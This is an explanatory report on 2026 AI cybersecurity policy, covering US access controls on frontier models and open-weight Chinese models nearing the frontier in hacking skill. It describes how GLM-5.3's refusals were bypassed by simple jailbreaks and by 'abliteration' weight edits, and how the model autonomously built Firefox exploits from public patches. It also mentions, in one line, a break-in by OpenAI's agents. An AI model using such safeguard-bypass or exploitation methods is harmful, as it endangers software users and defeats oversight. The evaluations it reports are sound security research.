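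Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

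Under the order, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. The review can therefore take place before any defender outside the government has the model. This could delay defenders' access by up to a month, a quarter of their whole head start if the open-weight lag is four months. Agencies could use the month to fix their own systems. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' programs had trouble reaching defenders of this kind.

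The White House denied that it was overseeing models and said that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. According to the analysis on Mondaq, however, taking part might be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

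On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to get a licence before any foreign person could use them. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

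The directive supports Shevlane's point that an API is easier to regulate than published weights. If the models had been open-weight, a similar letter would not have stopped copies that people had already downloaded.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two legal authorities. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

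The law firm found several weak points:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. Industry had relied on them, and they were still on its website.
- Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power.
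- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that the government had exceeded its authority.

Lutnick acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, warned officials that people could jailbreak Fable 5. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

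Anthropic was making an argument from marginal risk, two months after it had withheld its previous model from the public. If Anthropic was right, turning off Fable 5 denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

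### The approvals of 26 June

Two weeks later Lutnick wrote again. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

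Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. This makes more sense if officials were controlling who had access than if they were worried about what the model could do. They could check a hundred institutions but not the general public.

On the same day, OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Other accounts described a larger government role. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 of them, could use the model. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

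OpenAI agreed but objected to this becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had a financial interest in objecting, since it loses sales while a model is restricted, though it had made a similar complaint in April about Anthropic's choice of partners.

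Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after CAISI evaluated it (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. That may be enough to test a model's safeguards and fix the worst problems, but it gives defenders very little time, even if their software updates automatically.

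### Who chose the partners

On 17 July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the White House was deciding which companies could have the newest models. The article cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but one of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would also decide who got new models. That left the future of Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

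A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may be legally free to refuse a request but think refusing unwise, especially a few weeks after the government forced its main competitor to withdraw two models.

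Officials finished the framework by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they went through it with selected companies. People briefed on the meetings described the framework in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit its own employees' access.

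Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the limit on employees goes further than most earlier proposals. The limit would cover the internal use of unreleased models, which had worried Apollo Research.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The trusted-partner program had no public criteria for membership. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described confusion about the program outside the administration.

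Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern how companies supervise their models and do not settle who gets early access.

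### The administration's case and its critics

The administration says it stepped in because foreign intelligence services could use the models, and it defends its approach as fast. A Commerce spokesman defended the department's handling of Anthropic by saying it had worked through the problem "in just two weeks". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued for a flexible arrangement with industry, saying that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

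Cairncross has a point about technical thresholds, which quickly become outdated. But the government could keep its tests classified and still publish who may apply for early access, how long a decision takes and how to appeal, none of which depends on how capable the latest model is.

The complaint about due process came from supporters of regulation as well as skeptics. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the June approvals as "No law. No process. No oversight." She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give the job to a civilian agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with clear and transparent rules based on technical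 facts.

Critics also worried about favoritism, since early access is a commercial advantage. Without published criteria, neither officials nor a company they turn down can show whether the company was treated worse than a rival. Smaller developers also feared favoritism, because the largest laboratories had helped shape rules that the others could not read.

Foreign users had the least say. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. It also reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the American approach volatile and noted that such models help cyber defenders worldwide. In August it was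 unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. Many foreign companies run the same operating systems and browsers as American ones and need security fixes just as much.

### Foreign open-weight models

Several outlets reported in August that Chinese open-weight models fall outside the framework. Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, cited anonymous sources who said officials told American companies this at the meeting of 4 August. The White House had no immediate comment. Axios's own sources also said that the framework excludes open models in general, and that it should not be read as restricting them after release. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described American open-weight models as exempt too in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Nobody outside the process can check these reports against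 the framework's text.

Open models may not stay outside the Trump administration's AI framework. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told a meeting they were considering extending the framework to cover them. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

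The exemption changes little for Chinese developers, because the scheme is voluntary and they had no reason to join. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The government can also test open-weight models by downloading them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But it gets no warning before release and has no say in who gets the model first, because everyone gets it at once.

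As a result, the government reviews releases that a developer can still withdraw, but not open-weight releases, which nobody can withdraw. Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One plans to sell access through an API with filters and monitoring, and it waits up to 30 days before even its chosen partners can start. The other publishes its weights immediately, and users can remove the safeguards. An American company could avoid the review by publishing its weights, though few would give away their best product to save a month.

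How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 17 July, eight days after the public release of GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable. If a rival model is that close behind, delaying the American one gives defenders little benefit. Sacks concluded that the United States was losing the race by slowing itself down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded nearly the opposite and wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models, though an American law could not impose them on a laboratory in Beijing.

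Observers disagreed about who would gain from the exemption. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could help Chinese open-source companies. Some smaller developers of open models feared that customers would instead prefer closed models, which would appear to have the government's approval. Both could happen, since a bank might want that apparent approval while a start-up might want a cheaper model without the wait.

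The framework can still give the kind of early warning that NTIA proposed in 2024 if closed models reach dangerous capabilities first. But the government needs only to see the model to get that warning, not to choose which companies get access.

The administration also considered acting directly on Chinese models, for example by putting their developers on a trade blacklist or making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches. These measures would mostly affect American businesses and would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading the weights. Only China's government, which has its own export controls under discussion, could prevent the weights from being released online.

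## Open-weight models near the restricted frontier, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which gave the first good chance to test the argument that restricting access gains time. Within five months Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, had published the weights of two models with strong hacking abilities, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

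### Measuring the lag in hacking skill

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, was the first public estimate of this lag by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually need someone with more than ten years' experience.

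The other was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. In the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

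The new range slightly understates how far behind the other open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release.

AISI was less confident in the network result because it had only a few such simulations. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model probably looked better than it would against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would.

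One attack run through the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus, which may partly make up for using a weaker model.

The American centre, CAISI, reached nearly the same result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In CAISI's tests, open-weight models were therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI instead estimated a lag of four months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking. Anyone planning around the lag should probably treat a two-month difference between estimates as noise.

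Both institutes also measured how long GLM-5.2 took to match models from before April. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. CAISI compared the models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

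Private testers were more alarmed than CAISI. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. This is consistent with CAISI's findings, because finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that exploits it.

Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers were right, companies selling access through an API would have helped build an open-weight rival, as Shevlane had feared when he called for controls on reproduction. That would also be a reason to withhold a model like Mythos Preview from the public, because outsiders couldn't train on its answers.

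### GLM-5.3 and its two-week stage

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Z.ai wrote that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". The model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 within two months.

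Z.ai showed that the base model it had used for GLM-5.2 could support a model much better at hacking than the one it published in June, which is a problem for anyone who decides whether to publish a model by testing the finished version. Few outsiders could have made the same improvement, since Z.ai had staff and computing power that most criminals lack. But OpenAI had tried to estimate this kind of improvement before it published gpt-oss, and a rule based on the computing power used to train the base model would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 nearly alike.

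Z.ai had reported no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, it published scores on three hacking benchmarks and at first held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before the release. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the previous evening that anyone could download the model.

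Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Baptista and Chen add that the company framed the launch as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

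Vetted defenders got the model two weeks before everyone else, which combined staged release with differential access. Mythos Preview's first partners had months. Two weeks is enough to look for problems and repair a few flaws in software that updates itself, but the defenders would have had little time to search a large program thoroughly. Still, Z.ai had set an example, and one observer told Baptista and Chen that the management of open-weight risks in China was becoming more sophisticated.

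The licence allows commercial use, fine-tuning and private copies. IT之家 reports one exception, which requires organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service. That rule affects the largest cloud companies, which have the most to lose by ignoring it, but not a criminal who runs a private copy on rented servers.

Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests, but these safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, and its claim about Claude warrants some caution after Amazon's report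 of a jailbreak in June. But the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and the model refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

A user with a model's weights doesn't need a clever prompt to get past its refusals. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3 so that it stopped refusing, a technique called "abliteration". The edited model could still do most of its normal work.

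GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, so most people would rent it from a hosting company rather than run it privately. Solaiman and colleagues had argued in 2025 that such companies can monitor their customers much as a closed developer does. Epoch AI later accessed GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, and had it build attacks on a web browser without triggering any safeguards or refusals. Epoch AI had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same.

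### Had it caught up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic thought the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was close to its restricted model, Mythos Preview, at least at building attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

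Other tests are less clear, partly because they compare GLM-5.3 with newer models.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.6% | *GLM-5.3* |
| ExploitGym (building attacks, six hours per task) | 130 of 869 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 293 of 869 | *GLM-5.3* |
| ExploitBench (complete attacks) | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Kumari |
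| Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test | The Straits Times |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 matched OpenAI's best public model of July at finding flaws but was less than half as good at exploiting them. GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern, which is good news for defenders, who mostly need to find flaws. The pattern also suggests that the lag is shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them, so a single figure for both would be misleading.

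Estimates of the overall lag disagree on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. The Straits Times reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Counting back from the release of the weights, that would put it level with the systems of late April, after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's figure, which Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, would put it level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic's near tie on ExploitBench supports CAISI's estimate, but that benchmark covers one component of one browser and starts from a known flaw.

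### Was the window long enough?

If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the preparation window lasted 143 days, from 7 April to 28 August, or about 4.7 months. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the test, a browser that updates itself needed three months and hospital equipment needed ten. The browser would have been ready with more than one and a half months to spare, while the hospital equipment would have been over five months late.

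Defenders whom Anthropic admitted later had less time. Organizations that joined in the expansion of 2 June had 87 days before GLM-5.3 was released. By the time volunteer maintainers could first apply, on 6 October, anyone had been able to download the model for 39 days. GLM-5.3 came less than three months after Anthropic had forecast a gap of 6 to 12 months, though the forecast was about many companies and this was one model.

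Most of the flaws that Anthropic's partners had reported were still unrepaired in October, but an attacker using GLM-5.3 would have to find the same flaws to exploit them. It would be very useful to know how much the flaws that two models find in the same program overlap. If the overlap is small, repairing the flaws Mythos Preview found protects less against GLM-5.3 than the window test assumes.

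Firefox offers some discouraging evidence on this. Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to remove hundreds of flaws from the browser. In the autumn, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to attack later versions and succeeded, partly through an unpublished flaw.

### Turning repairs into attacks

The attacks on Firefox came from an experiment on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements, so a reader has to work out which changes fix security flaws.

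*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version came out. Epoch first told the model to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

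It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In one attempt the model used an upcoming fix to work out how to read and change the browser's memory, found that Firefox's other protections still blocked it, and added more stages until the page worked. Against the most recent versions it also needed to use the unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

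The $1,000 excludes preparation, and Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, partly to build a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. A criminal could skip much of that work by attacking real users, but would have to learn some of the same lessons. Epoch also spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success. Anthropic got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to produce an attack on Chrome for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention, but Anthropic gave the model flaws that were already known, so the result mainly concerns people who update late.

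The experiment weakens one argument for not worrying about open models, namely that AISLE's results with small open models can be discounted because AISLE had shown the models the right few lines of code. Anyone can find those lines in a published repair, so attackers get more such pointers as restricted models help defenders repair more flaws.

The window test therefore needs a correction, because it covers only the time before an open-weight equivalent arrives. After that, Epoch's results suggest that attackers may need only 12 to 48 hours to exploit the flaw each new repair reveals. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may be too slow. Epoch recommended keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, delivering them to users faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

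Open-source projects will find it hard to keep fixes private because their contributors work in public. Closed software isn't safe either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out Windows fixes from the compiled program. Epoch's experiment shows what an attacker could do, but nobody has shown that an attacker has done it. Epoch made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

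### The disclosures of October

The number of serious flaws made public jumped in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on 30 October, reports that people had started calling the month "Black October" after disclosures that included PHP2Shell and flaws affecting GitLab, a service for storing and building software. Reported hacks also rose, and emergency response teams were strained. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions.

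The flood of disclosures in the autumn is about what one would expect if differential access were working, since a disclosure usually means that somebody reported a flaw instead of exploiting it. Defenders had been searching with Mythos Preview since April, Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes, and companies had been scanning their own code with public models. GLM-5.3's weights had come out two months earlier, but the timing alone is not a reason to blame the release. Z.ai's models were also finding flaws for maintainers, so open weights probably account for some of the disclosures.

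Lambert links none of the October attacks to an open-weight model. He also notes that cryptocurrency firms have long suffered thefts, so the Binance case is poor evidence of anything new. The clearest report of harm came in August, when Axios wrote that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That was before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

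There is plenty of evidence that defenders found more flaws and very little that open weights caused damage, but the latter is weak reassurance because such damage is hard to trace. OpenAI could count the people it caught misusing GPT-3 because their requests passed through its servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no such record, and investigators may never learn which model an intruder used.

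### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and had long defended open models, argued a few weeks before October's wave that the fears about Mythos Preview had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of change. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no disaster. He thought people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a prediction that events could disprove, and were set up to be wrong.

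On 30 October he reconsidered. He largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how everyone works with software. He gave more credit to people who had described a new period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He still thought some of the language in April had been exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

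His best argument is that harm takes several steps. Epoch's attack on Firefox works only if the attacker also gets people to visit the page and then profits from the stolen files. A test that ends when the model has read a file omits most of these steps.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argued that criminal groups mostly aren't held up by any single task, so a better tool for finding flaws might change little for them. But a capable agent that runs privately and helps with every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, could change a great deal. If he is right, comparing models on how well they build attacks misses the larger risk, and the important event was Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June.

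The claim about an open Mythos has a bigger gap. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent 143 days with Mythos Preview and had repaired at least some of the worst flaws. An accidental release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. A quiet September is therefore consistent with Lambert's view that the danger was exaggerated, with Anthropic's view that the head start worked, and with the possibility that criminals need more than a month to adopt a new tool. There is no comparison case, which also made GPT-2 hard to interpret in 2019.

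The October disclosures don't settle the dispute either, because both sides expected them. Evidence that could distinguish the two views would need to show how many attacks used flaws that Mythos Preview had found but nobody had repaired, and how many began after a repair was published but before it reached the affected systems.

### The arguments after GLM-5.3

In Anthropic's September post, Fasano and colleagues claim a smaller benefit from restricting access than the company's April announcement seemed to promise. They say that limiting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, and that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". They object mainly that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, and they accept that defenders can benefit from the model. They don't argue that keeping Mythos 5 from the public will now keep its abilities from criminals for long.

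OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar complaint on 17 August, warning that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking ability would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, and pointed to early tests of other open-weight models, including a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes in July. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap open models. Their warnings may still be right, but this is a reason to prefer the institutes' figures to theirs.

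Advocates of open weights also made concessions. Z.ai delayed a release because of what the model could do, implicitly accepting that some models need a review before publication. Lambert stopped using the word "fine". They still argue that restriction leaves out the defenders who most need help, and they have better examples than in 2023. Hugging Face, for instance, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

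That leaves considerable room for releases between fully open and fully closed. Z.ai's review was a small step towards the evidence that Özcan and colleagues wanted before a developer opens a model, although Z.ai alone decided how long the review lasted. A longer stage would help more. If Z.ai had given its partners three months instead of two weeks, the browser in the example could have completed its whole cycle of finding flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes before the public got the weights. But Z.ai would have lost customers by waiting, since it was competing with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and nobody compensates a developer for a delay.

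Governments could remove some of that pressure by making every developer wait. The compulsory American reviews that Dario Amodei wanted would not apply to Z.ai, but Chinese rules could. If the export controls that the Chinese government was discussing covered the weights of the most capable models, the lag that Western defenders rely on might immediately grow by months, though people would keep the copies of GLM-5.3 already on their machines. Chinese officials would then decide, for their own reasons, how long defenders had to prepare, and could shorten that time again without consulting them.
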